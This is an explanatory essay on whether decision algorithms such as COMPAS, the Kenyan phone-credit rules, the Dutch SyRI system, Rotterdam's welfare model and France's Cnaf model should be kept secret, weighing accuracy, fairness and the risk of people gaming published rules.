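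In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, with comments open until February 2026. The draft would require machine-generated evidence presented without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. It would not by itself give defendants the code, and it would not have helped Loomis, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

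### Four hundred strangers and two inputs

Information must be valuable because it is secret to count as a trade secret, and Chan (2024) asks whether the COMPAS algorithm meets that requirement. The answer depends largely on how hard it is for an outsider to match the algorithm's performance. Researchers could test this because the news organisation ProPublica had published COMPAS scores and arrest records from Broward County, Florida.

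Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS's predictions with those of members of the public. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from 7,214 people arrested in the county in 2013 and 2014, according to an Economist article in the AI Incident Database. They wrote a short description of each defendant, giving sex, age, earlier convictions and the current charge. They recruited 400 people online, showed each person 50 descriptions, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average and COMPAS 65%, according to Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*.

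Dressel and Farid also trained a logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Given the seven facts that the participants had seen, it was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. Given only age and the number of previous convictions, it was right 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). These differences are too small to call either model better, and both were wrong about a third of the time.

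Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the COMPAS risk score uses six inputs, not 137, because most of the questions assess what help a person needs. The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their two-input model on the same people, which would inflate its accuracy. It took the near tie between that model and COMPAS as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well.

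The correction about inputs is fair, but it makes the score look simpler and therefore easier to replace. The suspicion about testing is reasonable, though a model with two inputs has little capacity to memorise thousands of cases. The tie does suggest that COMPAS performs about as well as other models, but that is no reason for a court to accept a secret formula when a public one would do as well.

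The result for members of the public has held up less well. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found people and algorithms about equally accurate, but algorithms did better on three other datasets. People fell further behind when they were not told after each guess whether they were right, and judges rarely get such prompt feedback. This is a good argument for using statistics in court, but not for choosing COMPAS over the two-input model, which is also an algorithm.

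### A rule short enough to memorise

CORELS finds short lists of if-then rules, which people can apply without the arithmetic that a logistic regression requires. It looks for the list with the lowest error rate after adding a small penalty for each rule. In the comparison with COMPAS, the penalty was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct the result for at least one person in 200 to be included. CORELS does not need to try every list, because it discards all lists that start with certain rules if it can prove that none of them could beat the best one found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no better list exists among those it was allowed to build.

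Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, print a model that CORELS found for predicting arrest:

1. If the person is male and aged 19 or 20, predict an arrest.
2. If the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

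*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares such lists with COMPAS on the Broward data. The test divided the defendants into ten groups. CORELS learned a list from nine groups and predicted reoffending in the tenth, repeating this until it had been tested on every group. On average, the lists were right in 66.5% of cases and COMPAS in 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of reoffending. Both figures varied by nearly two percentage points from one group to another, so this too is a tie. CORELS was always tested on people it had not learned from, so equivant's suspicion about the two-input model does not apply here. But all the defendants came from one county, and another county might need a different list.

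The comparison also reduces ten COMPAS levels to two, which discards information a judge might want. The rule list cannot distinguish someone with four prior offences from someone with forty. A short rule also does not remove racial disparities, since both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for black defendants than for white ones.

Rudin and her co-authors do not recommend using this particular list, and its flaws are easy to see. A 22-year-old with three prior offences counts as a risk only until he turns 23. A 20-year-old with a clean record counts as a risk if he is a man but not if she is a woman. Loomis, with 12 earlier arrests, would probably have met the third condition and been rated high risk again. But he would have known that his sex played no part in the rating, and could have appealed on other grounds.

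### Reconstructing the secret formula

Northpointe's guide for practitioners printed an equation for the COMPAS violence score. It adds up a person's age, age at first arrest and three subscales drawn from the questionnaire, each multiplied by an undisclosed weight. If the equation is right, every extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who also helped to develop CORELS, tested this on the Broward data with Wang and Coker in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They picked out people with no known criminal history whose current arrest was their first, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. On a graph of score against age, these people should lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve.

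An earlier version of the article, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), estimates the curve. Before conversion to the 1-to-10 scale, the score falls by about 0.2 for each year of age up to 21 and by only 0.025 for each year after 48, so a year counts about eight times as much for a 20-year-old as for a 50-year-old. The researchers based this estimate on 92 people, without any of the answers about work and education that feed into the score, and only equivant can check whether it is right.

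The shape of the curve matters because ProPublica concluded in 2016 that black defendants got higher scores than white ones even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* notes that Northpointe had disclosed some of the factors in the formula but not the calculations. ProPublica's analysis sorted people into only three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. This treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old alike, so if the black defendants in a group are younger on average than the white ones, part of the effect of youth looks like an effect of race. Rudin and her co-authors argue that ProPublica made the wrong assumption about age, and they reject its conclusion, but they do not show that COMPAS is fair. They found that a model using only age does as badly as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure of unfairness. They also found people with long criminal records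 and low scores, and could not tell whether these were mistakes.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company. As Rudin and colleagues quote them, they called the printed equation "a clearly informal description" and said that transformations of variables were beyond the scope of a practitioner's guide. They came close to conceding that the score follows a curve with age. Anyone who took the equation literally, as a journalist or a defence lawyer might, would have got the effect of age wrong.

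Jackson and Mendoza also said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. If so, the authorities had information that was kept from the people they were judging, yet in Loomis's case the state and the defence still disagreed about how COMPAS treated sex. Jackson and Mendoza added that CORELS itself is far from simple. The software is intricate, but a defendant has to understand only the rules it produces.

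The company says COMPAS is a logistic regression on a small number of transformed inputs, so its complexity was never a strong reason to keep it secret. Rudin and her co-authors accept that COMPAS took years of painstaking research and that a company might reasonably want to protect that investment. They doubt that courts need to buy it when academics build equally accurate models and publish them. They also report that the company was trying to patent its model. A patent would require the company to publish the model, but would stop competitors from using it for 20 years.

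### Why many models tie

Whether people reoffend depends partly on things that no model can predict from a questionnaire or criminal file, such as whether they find work or who is on patrol. Much of what the file can predict comes from a person's age and criminal record, and many of the other answers overlap with those two, so a great many different formulas make nearly the same number of mistakes. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The more formulas there are that come close to the best accuracy, the more likely it is that at least one of them is simple.

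*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova et al., 2023) gives theoretical and experimental reasons to expect simple models to match complex ones more often when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with the same recorded facts often turn out differently. Outcomes are noisy in both criminal justice and lending, and a competition run by the credit scoring company FICO tested the idea on loans.

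Equally accurate models can classify the same person differently. Two models that each misclassify 340 of 1,000 defendants could give different results for as many as 680 of them, if they have no errors in common. An equally accurate formula might give a low-risk rating to a defendant whom COMPAS rates as high risk. Whoever picks the formula therefore also picks who goes into the high-risk group, and needs a reason other than accuracy for that choice.

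Simple models often match complicated ones on data in tables, but not always. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on millions of artificial tables. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, it was on average more accurate than the best earlier methods. An organisation may be right that its complicated model predicts better than a simple one, but it can prove this by publishing both models' results on the same held-out cases. It also has to repeat the test as populations change. A 2026 study of COMPAS at a New Mexico jail, the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, notes that the jail's previous validation was in 2020.

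Short rules fail on photographs and text. Each column of a criminal record means something to a person, but a single pixel does not, and the same word can matter in one sentence and not in another. A rule such as "if the lump has a ragged edge, suspect cancer" is short only because something else has already found the lump and its edge. Neural networks learn such features in their intermediate layers, and nobody has matched their performance on general images or language with a list of rules. Rudin has worked on a compromise, a network that classifies a bird by matching parts of the picture to similar parts of stored examples. A person can check whether the beaks look alike, but cannot follow the weights the network uses to measure the resemblance.

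## A field experiment in Kenya on gaming a known decision rule

A defendant who reads the four rules that CORELS found for predicting arrest can do little to change the prediction, because he cannot change his age or his past offences. Many other systems score things that people can change, sometimes easily. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books at home should help to predict which applicants will succeed. But once parents know that the number counts, they can buy books that nobody reads, which raises the child's score without improving her prospects. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

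### A lender, its applicants and the price of a faked point

Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a contest between two players. Jury is the organisation that makes the decisions, and Contestant stands for all the people it decides about. Their model has four parts:

- x is the set of true facts about an applicant.
- h(x) is the right answer for that applicant, 1 for approval and −1 for refusal.
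- f is the rule that Jury publishes, which also gives 1 or −1.
- c(x, y) is what it costs the applicant to change the facts from x to y.

Jury moves first and commits to f. Each applicant then sees f and chooses the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Hardt and colleagues write this choice as Δ(x). Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), which is the share of applicants who get the correct answer for their original facts even though the rule is applied only to the altered ones. Moving from refusal (−1) to approval (1) is a gain of 2, so a refused applicant will alter the facts if some change that wins approval has a cost c(x, y) below 2.

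The units are arbitrary. Suppose a lender approves anyone with 10 points, and that people with 10 or more really do repay while the rest do not. Approval is worth 6 to an applicant, and each faked point costs 2. Someone with 9 points pays 2 to reach the threshold and someone with 8 pays 4. Someone with 7 pays 6 and just breaks even, while someone with 6 would have to pay 8 and doesn't bother. If people who break even go ahead, everyone with 7 or more gets through. (Hardt and colleagues assume that such people stay put, which would change the result only for those with exactly 7.)

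The lender can respond by raising the threshold to 13:

| True points | Spent on faking, threshold 10 | Result | Spent on faking, threshold 13 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 0 | refused | 0 | refused |
| 7 | 6 | approved | 0 | refused |
| 8 | 4 | approved | 0 | refused |
| 9 | 2 | approved | 0 | refused |
| 10 | 0 | approved | 6 | approved |
| 11 | 0 | approved | 4 | approved |
| 12 | 0 | approved | 2 | approved |
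| 13 or more | 0 | approved | 0 | approved |

With the higher threshold, the lender is right about everybody again, but good borrowers with 10 to 12 points now have to fake extra points to get a loan they already deserved, and those who won't are refused. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, credit Milli and colleagues with studying this "social burden", the raised bar for people who already qualify.

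The repair also depends on everyone facing the same costs. If the threshold is 13 and each extra point costs 1, an applicant with 7 points can reach it and break even. If each point costs another applicant 4, she will give up even if she starts with 11, because the two she lacks would cost her 8. The lender needs a threshold of at least 14 to keep him out and one of 12 or less to let her in, so no single threshold can do both.

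A lender that knows what changes would cost its applicants can sometimes calculate the best rule. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases like the books, where the cost of a change is the price of what the parents add. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do so in a reasonable time for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result by showing that, under standard assumptions, it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than its near neighbours.

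Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard model even when there was little gaming and they had somewhat misjudged how much effort gaming took. But they had to assume how spammers would react, and real people may be lazier or more inventive than they assumed.

### Paying people in Nairobi to look rich

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight showed people a decision rule that they stood to gain from gaming. They reported first results in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), and the later version covers more data.

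The researchers chose Kenya because many people there borrow through phone apps that set credit limits based on how applicants use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. Lenders kept their rules secret, but borrowers tried to work them out anyway. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of their phone use, including when they called and texted, which other apps they used and how they charged the battery. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid participants according to what the app's data suggested about them, such as whether they had a high income. Participants had answered a survey when they joined, so the researchers knew what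 each person should have received.

For the first weeks, participants got the same payment however they used their phones. The researchers then offered rewards for single behaviours chosen at random, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. People responded to the rewards, but changed some behaviours far more than others. The number of texts sent was 49 times as responsive to a reward as the number of people called during working hours. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on somebody else. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

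In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, say, high earners. The researchers randomly chose who would see the formula. Some participants were told only which characteristic the app would guess and how much they could earn, while others also saw the whole calculation in plain language. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives an example: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants who saw the formula could use sliders to try out different numbers. Nobody who had seen a formula was later given a challenge about the same characteristic with the formula hidden.

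The ordinary rule for income came from LASSO, a common method that fits a weighted sum and drops inputs that add little. It paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Participants who had to guess the formula made on average about 5 fewer calls a week and sent 12 more texts, both of which lowered their pay. Those who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent 17 fewer texts. Each of these averages could be due to chance, but the pattern held across the characteristics the researchers tested. Among people who knew the formula, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction, compared with 38% among people who did not.

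### How much accuracy the rules lost

Björkegren and colleagues measured error as the typical gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them, with large gaps counting extra. Averaged over all the characteristics, the results were:

| Rule | Error with formula hidden | Error with formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed to anticipate gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

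Showing people the ordinary formula raised its error by 23%. If a lender published its formula and also switched to the rule designed to account for gaming, its error would rise from $3.78 to $4.13, or 9.3%, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

To design the second rule, the researchers used the rewards for single behaviours to estimate what each change cost people. They assumed that the cost rises with the square of the change: moving a behaviour from its natural level x to a new level x* costs ½c(x* − x)², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. If the rule pays β for each unit, a person does best to keep going until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives

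x* = x + β/c.

Björkegren and colleagues estimated c at 0.035 for outgoing texts, so a deduction of 0.395 cents a text should lead people to send about 11 fewer texts a week. For outgoing calls c was 0.48, so a reward of 0.625 cents a call should produce only about one extra call a week. An ordinary method picks the weights that best predict income from observed behaviour, x, but the researchers picked the weights that would best predict it from x*, the behaviour those weights would bring about. Their income rule cut the deduction for outgoing texts from 0.395 cents to 0.107, dropped incoming texts, added a deduction for evening texts and left the weight on calls nearly unchanged.

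Gaming makes the rule less accurate because some people change their behavior much more than others, and the rule can't distinguish someone who makes many extra calls to game it from someone who always makes a lot of calls. If everyone changed by the same amount, the rule could subtract that amount, much as the lender in the example raised its threshold by three points.

Some features of the experiment probably made gaming look worse than it would be elsewhere. No formula had more than three inputs, participants had a calculator, and the researchers had explained ways to change each kind of behaviour when participants joined. Phone use was also a very weak proxy for income, explaining less than 3% of its variation. An error of $3.78 is about as large as the average payment, so the formulas predicted poorly even when nobody knew them. For income alone, showing participants the ordinary formula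 raised the error by less than 4%, which could be chance. The average increase of 23% includes characteristics such as how many texts a person had sent in an earlier week, which a formula would predict from texting, the easiest behaviour to change.

Participants had only a week at a time to game the rule, with a few dollars at stake, and a professional fraudster would try harder. The 2020 version of the paper cites a welfare programme in Colombia where local officials learned the eligibility rule. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

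The comparison also assumes that an unpublished rule stays completely secret. The researchers could ensure that for a few weeks, but a lender with a million customers can't. The 2020 version therefore treats its estimate of the loss from transparency as an upper limit.

Companies that keep a rule secret usually also retrain it from time to time to catch up with what people have learned. Björkegren and colleagues set up a simulation to show how badly retraining can fail. An ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining moved the weight to other behaviours and reduced the error to about 1,500. People then changed those behaviours, the next round of retraining put the weight back where it had been, and the error returned to 4,200. A rule that anticipated the gaming had an error of about 7. Retraining did much better with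 the Kenyan data. After about four rounds it came close to the rule that anticipated gaming, but then it started to get worse again.

The researchers could predict the loss from publishing their rules, which is perhaps the most useful result for settling arguments about secrecy. Using only the responses to rewards for single behaviours, their model predicted a loss of 9.8% from publishing the gaming-resistant rules, and the measured loss was 9.3%. An organisation could run the same kind of test without revealing its weights, or even which of the tested behaviours it uses. So a lender that refuses to explain its decisions for fear of gaming can estimate roughly how much gaming an explanation would cause.

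The test would require paying people to change their behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues tried the cheaper method of asking 171 people, some of them researchers, to guess how Kenyans would respond. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

### When a response to disclosure does harm

Tax offices, police forces and credit bureaus all say that people would game their systems if they knew how they worked. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, think such claims are usually too broad. The two law professors set out three conditions for harmful gaming:

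1. The system uses proxies that are only loosely tied to what the decision ought to depend on.
2. The people it judges can, in practice, change those proxies.
3. The changes lead to wrong decisions.

An employer, for instance, would ideally know how well a candidate will do the job. Past performance in a very similar job is a close proxy, and almost the only way to improve it is to do that job well. Often the employer has no reliable information about it and relies instead on the candidate's education, test scores or apparent energy in an interview. These are looser proxies, and a candidate may be able to improve some of them without becoming a better employee.

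The second condition excludes many cases. People can rarely break into a database and alter their records, so they have to change the behaviour that the records describe. For instance, fear of gaming would not have justified hiding that the Finnish credit score counted mother tongue. Cofone and Strandburg quote two legal scholars, Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who accept that gaming is a real problem for search engines, because anyone can set up web pages that link to one another. But Citron and Pasquale think the signals used in credit scoring are far harder to fake.

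Cofone and Strandburg add that complexity makes gaming harder. In a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, an applicant who learns that the model uses outgoing calls may still not know whether more calls would help someone with her other characteristics. The Kenyan results are consistent with this. Participants found it harder to change how much their talk time varied than how long they talked on average, and people in focus groups struggled with formulas that contained decimals. An organisation that calls its model too complex for anyone to understand therefore weakens its own claim that people would exploit it. The claim could still be true, because a cheat needs to find only one easy change that works and, like the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards, doesn't need to understand the whole model.

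Cofone and Strandburg depart furthest from Hardt's model in their third condition. In that model, the right answer depends on the applicant's original facts, so any change in response to the rule counts as gaming. A pupil who learns that an exam covers algebra, studies algebra and passes would be gaming the exam. Cofone and Strandburg say that a response to disclosure can be good for everyone if it makes people more deserving of the result they want. It can also correct a mistake in the system. When Glenn Rodríguez found the wrong answer on his COMPAS form and tried to have it changed, he wanted a better score, but the correction would also have made the score more accurate.

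Some responses to a known rule are hard to classify as gaming. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, people named qualifying for a larger digital loan as one of their top five reasons for saving money in their phone accounts. People who deposit money before applying and withdraw it afterwards are gaming the lender, but those who leave it there have savings and are probably more likely to repay. The lender sees the same balance on the day of the application in both cases, and would have to check again a few months later to tell them apart.

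Gaming can even make a prediction more accurate. If the people who find it easiest to change a behaviour are also the ones the organisation is looking for, the change helps to identify them. For example, an employer hiring for a technical job might be glad that a candidate had worked out how to do well on its screening test.

Cofone and Strandburg also point out that the organisation decides how easy its system is to game. It can look for closer proxies, or keep using loose ones and hide them. Hiding them is often cheaper for the organisation, but people who never learn why they were refused bear much of the harm. The gaming-resistant rules in Kenya took weeks of paid experiments, and a lender that can say "people would game it" has little reason to go to that trouble. Even a lender that does may stop too soon for everyone else, because, according to the 2020 version of the Kenyan study,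 a company may be content with an accurate rule that makes all its applicants waste effort on faking.

Secrecy may still be justified in some cases, but probably only for the parts of a decision rule that meet all three conditions. A lender that scores phone use could tell an applicant that his missed payments counted against him without mentioning his texting. The Kenyan participants saw every weight in the formula, which is much more than a lender needs to disclose to explain one refusal.

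### When applicants guess wrong

Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy is not a robust defence against gaming, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule by watching whom it accepts. Ghalme and colleagues asked what happens when people learn the rule imperfectly. In their model, a lender has prepared for gaming but also keeps its rule, f, secret. Applicants estimate the rule from how it treated some other people, such as their friends. They then change their details to satisfy this estimate, f̂, but the lender judges them by f.

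Let err(f, f̂) be the share of people the lender gets wrong in this situation, and err(f, f) the share it would get wrong if everyone knew the rule. Ghalme and colleagues call the difference the price of opacity:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

If it is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

When applicants knew that the lender's threshold was 13, the lender made no mistakes, because good borrowers with 10, 11 or 12 points faked the points they lacked. Now suppose the lender hides the threshold and applicants believe it is 12. Those with 10 or 11 points fake their way to 12 and stop, and those with 12 do nothing. The lender refuses them all, although every one of them would have repaid. The applicants' estimate was wrong only about people with exactly 12 points, yet it led to wrong decisions about people with 10 and 11 as well. Ghalme and colleagues show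 that this happens more generally. People who game a rule gather just past where they think the threshold lies, so a small error about its position can lead to the refusal of a large group who would have been approved under a published rule.

A wrong guess can also help the lender. If it had left its threshold at 10 and kept it secret, and applicants had believed it was 9, people with 7 or 8 points would have faked their way to 9 and been correctly refused. Ghalme and colleagues accept that the price of opacity can be negative, and that a lender that hasn't prepared for gaming can sometimes do better with a secret rule than with the best possible public one. But this depends on whether applicants guess too low or too high, and a lender that hides its rule doesn't know what they believe.

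In Kenya the price of opacity was negative, meaning that both kinds of rule made smaller errors when the formula was hidden, even the one designed to withstand gaming. Two differences from Ghalme's model probably explain this. Participants had little chance to learn a hidden formula from other people's results. Their payments also changed gradually with each call or text, so a slightly wrong guess cost them a few cents, whereas a borrower who falls one point short of a threshold loses the whole loan. Most credit decisions are closer to the loan example, but the Kenyan evidence has the advantage of coming from people who actually gamed a rule.

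Ghalme and colleagues also ran their model on a large set of loan requests and found that the price of opacity could be high. Secrecy most harmed applicants with few social connections, who could learn from fewer other people's results.

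## Secret welfare fraud models in the Netherlands and France

The Dutch state kept the workings of a fraud detection system secret, even from the judges who had to decide whether it was lawful. The state feared the system would become less accurate if people knew how it worked. In Nairobi, researchers measured this kind of loss when people could read a rule.

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) looked for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the system combined records from municipalities, the tax office, benefits agencies and other public bodies. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and education. A foundation replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model. Each warning sign, or indicator, added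 points, and rarer ones added more. If the total reached a cut-off, government analysts reviewed the case and could issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating. The report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

### A model withheld from the judges

Civil society groups sued the state in 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. The state told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree to find discrepancies between existing records and did not learn by itself. The state therefore could not argue that the system was too complex to explain. The court could not check this description because the state had not disclosed the model or its indicators. The state said citizens could adjust their conduct if it did.

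The court tested the SyRI law against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and lets a state interfere with it only as far as a legitimate aim requires. The court accepted that fraud was costing hundreds of millions of euros, that fighting it was a legitimate aim, and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. But the interference also had to be proportionate, and the court could not tell whether it was without knowing how SyRI chose people. The state said that inspectors had validated the indicators, but the court could not confirm this. People could also hardly defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had led to it.

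The court was also concerned about discrimination. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court reasoned that, with so much data, the system might inadvertently pick people out for being poor or having an immigrant background, and that nobody outside the government could tell whether the state had prevented this. Analysts checked the results for errors, but their method was also secret. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the law on SyRI had no binding effect.

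The ruling left room for some secrecy. The court objected to a secret model without other safeguards to compensate, and noted that no independent body reviewed SyRI projects before they began. Such a body could have examined the model in confidence, as courts and regulators may now do with an Austrian credit bureau's formula.

The state's fear was reasonable for some indicators. Parliamentary papers had given a few examples, including a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles in a short time. A fraudster who read that could register the next car in someone else's name. That is a reason to keep such indicators from fraudsters, but it doesn't justify withholding them from the court, as the state did.

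### Running Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam eventually gave its model to journalists. The city had used machine learning since 2017 to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, at first with a model from the consulting firm Accenture. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year, and officials could visit their homes and count the toothbrushes.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, spent nearly two years getting the files. Rotterdam first released the code, the list of inputs and its own performance tests. It released the model itself when it faced possible court action, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Pulitzer Center, 2023), the story Lighthouse published with WIRED. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent a web page with charts of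 each input. The page's source code contained the actual records, without names. The city said this should not have happened.

The model had 315 inputs and 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Training added the trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model combined the trees' values into a score between 0 and 1. The training records covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated. About half had broken the rules, some only by making mistakes on a form.

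Nobody can tell whom the model will flag by reading its 500 trees, but the journalists could run it as often as they liked. To test the effect of sex, they made two copies of the records, changed everyone to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the high-risk group, the top tenth. When the journalists did the same with all the inputs on Dutch language skills, people who struggled with Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people who spoke it well. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in it as a single Dutch man.

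They also tested how changing an invented person's details affected their rank on the city's list, where anyone with a rank number above about 27,000 risked an investigation. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815. Making the person a woman added 4,542 to that number, and giving her two children added 2,134. A recent break-up after a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. Together, these changes put her at about 28,700.

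The city's own tests found the model 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at a graph of its performance and called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh given the city's result, but the model's accuracy was so low that gaming could not have reduced it much.

### What a claimant could have changed

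People can game an input only if they can change it, which is one of Cofone and Strandburg's three conditions for harmful gaming. Few of the inputs that the journalists described meet it:

| Input | What a claimant could do about it |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, native language | Nothing |
| Length of the last relationship | Nothing, once it is over |
| Dutch language requirement | Learn Dutch and pass the exam |
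| Neighbourhood, number of roommates | Move house, or lie about it |
| Number of emails sent to the city | Send more or fewer |
| Comments on appearance or attitude | Try to impress the caseworker |

Age mattered most, with nearly three times the impact of the next input, and younger people scored higher. The city could have published its use of age, sex and native language without helping anyone change their score. These inputs are also the most likely to prompt discrimination complaints, so keeping them secret did more to protect the city from challenge than to prevent gaming.

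Someone who learns Dutch to lower a score has done what the welfare rules require. Someone who lies about roommates is gaming the model, but is also making the kind of false statement the city's investigators were looking for. The email count is the clearest case for secrecy because changing it takes no effort. The city could have dropped that input, or withheld it and published the rest.

Publishing an input that nobody can change carries another risk. An older man who speaks fluent Dutch might conclude that the city is unlikely to investigate him, and decide to cheat. Random checks, which Rotterdam was already carrying out, reduce this risk because they give everyone some chance of being inspected.

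### What officials fear

*Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) reports what 27 people who built or ran such systems in five countries thought about openness. Most were public servants, working in areas such as tax, policing, prisons and child protection. The head of analytics at one tax agency was willing to say which sectors and sizes of business it was modelling, but feared that the model would become less useful if its weights were public. A police contractor said people in his field worried that a gang might send nine people through an application process to look for loopholes, so that a tenth could reliably get a passport.

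Some officials also worried about their own colleagues. One tax agency told its auditors what the model was meant to find, such as businesses heading for bankruptcy, but not which indicators had flagged a particular case. It feared that auditors would otherwise follow their own idea of the model and ignore its results. Rotterdam's model had a similar weakness, because 54 of its 315 inputs were caseworkers' judgements. A caseworker who knew how the model used them could have changed a claimant's ranking far more easily than the claimant could.

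These officials knew their systems, so their fears deserve some weight. But Veale found that most of the concern was pre-emptive rather than based on experience with models in use. The British and Dutch prison systems already published the weights of models that predict reoffending. Several tax agencies had also chosen simpler models than they could have built, because their own staff wanted to understand them.

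### France publishes the new model and withholds the old one

For years, Cnaf, France's national family benefits fund, also argued that disclosing its model would help people game it. Its local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month. The model scores each household's risk of having been overpaid by at least 600 euros over at least six months, and inspectors work from a list sorted by score. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained versions used between 2010 and 2018. According to a memo by the trade union CGT Finances, Cnaf refused to release the version then in use because fraudsters who identified the criteria could put together fraudulent files.

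In October 2024, fifteen organisations challenged the model before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, alleging discrimination and breaches of data protection law. On 15 January 2026, Cnaf published the code of a new model, including every input and weight. According to the claimants' brief, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of its code in court five days later and did not mention the publication.

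Cnaf had still not released the previous model, built in 2018 and used until January 2026, although the lawsuit began as a challenge to that version. La Quadrature du Net (2026) formally requested it on 28 January and had received no answer when it filed the brief. The gaming argument is weak here because nobody can game a model that no longer scores anyone, and Cnaf has already published the current model on its website.

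Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains the new model, a logistic regression that Cnaf chose because people can understand it. Its weights come from 12,000 randomly chosen files that inspectors had checked. One version uses 17 inputs and covers months before France began to fill in claimants' income declarations automatically, and another uses 11 inputs and covers the months since. Cnaf gives each weight as an odds ratio, the number by which a fact multiplies the odds of a large overpayment if everything else stays the same. In the 11-input version, having a child over 19 at home has an odds ratio of 2.1. A household with a 20% chance of a large overpayment has odds of 1 to 4, so such a child would raise them to 2.1 to 4, a chance of about 34%.

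Cnaf left nationality, sex and address out of its model to reduce the risk of discrimination. It also left out how often people log in or contact their office, which removes some of the inputs that are easiest to game. Changing many of the remaining inputs, such as income or the amount of benefit received, would also change what a household gets, so a claimant can seldom change them just to lower the score.

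One input loses value once people know about it. Claimants can correct the income figure that the state has filled in for them. If they lower it by more than 150 euros a month on average, in at least two quarterly declarations that a specialist unit has not verified, their risk score rises by a factor of 2.9. A cheat could lower the figure by 140 euros instead. Cnaf published the threshold anyway. The damage is small, because staying under the threshold limits how much income a cheat can hide.

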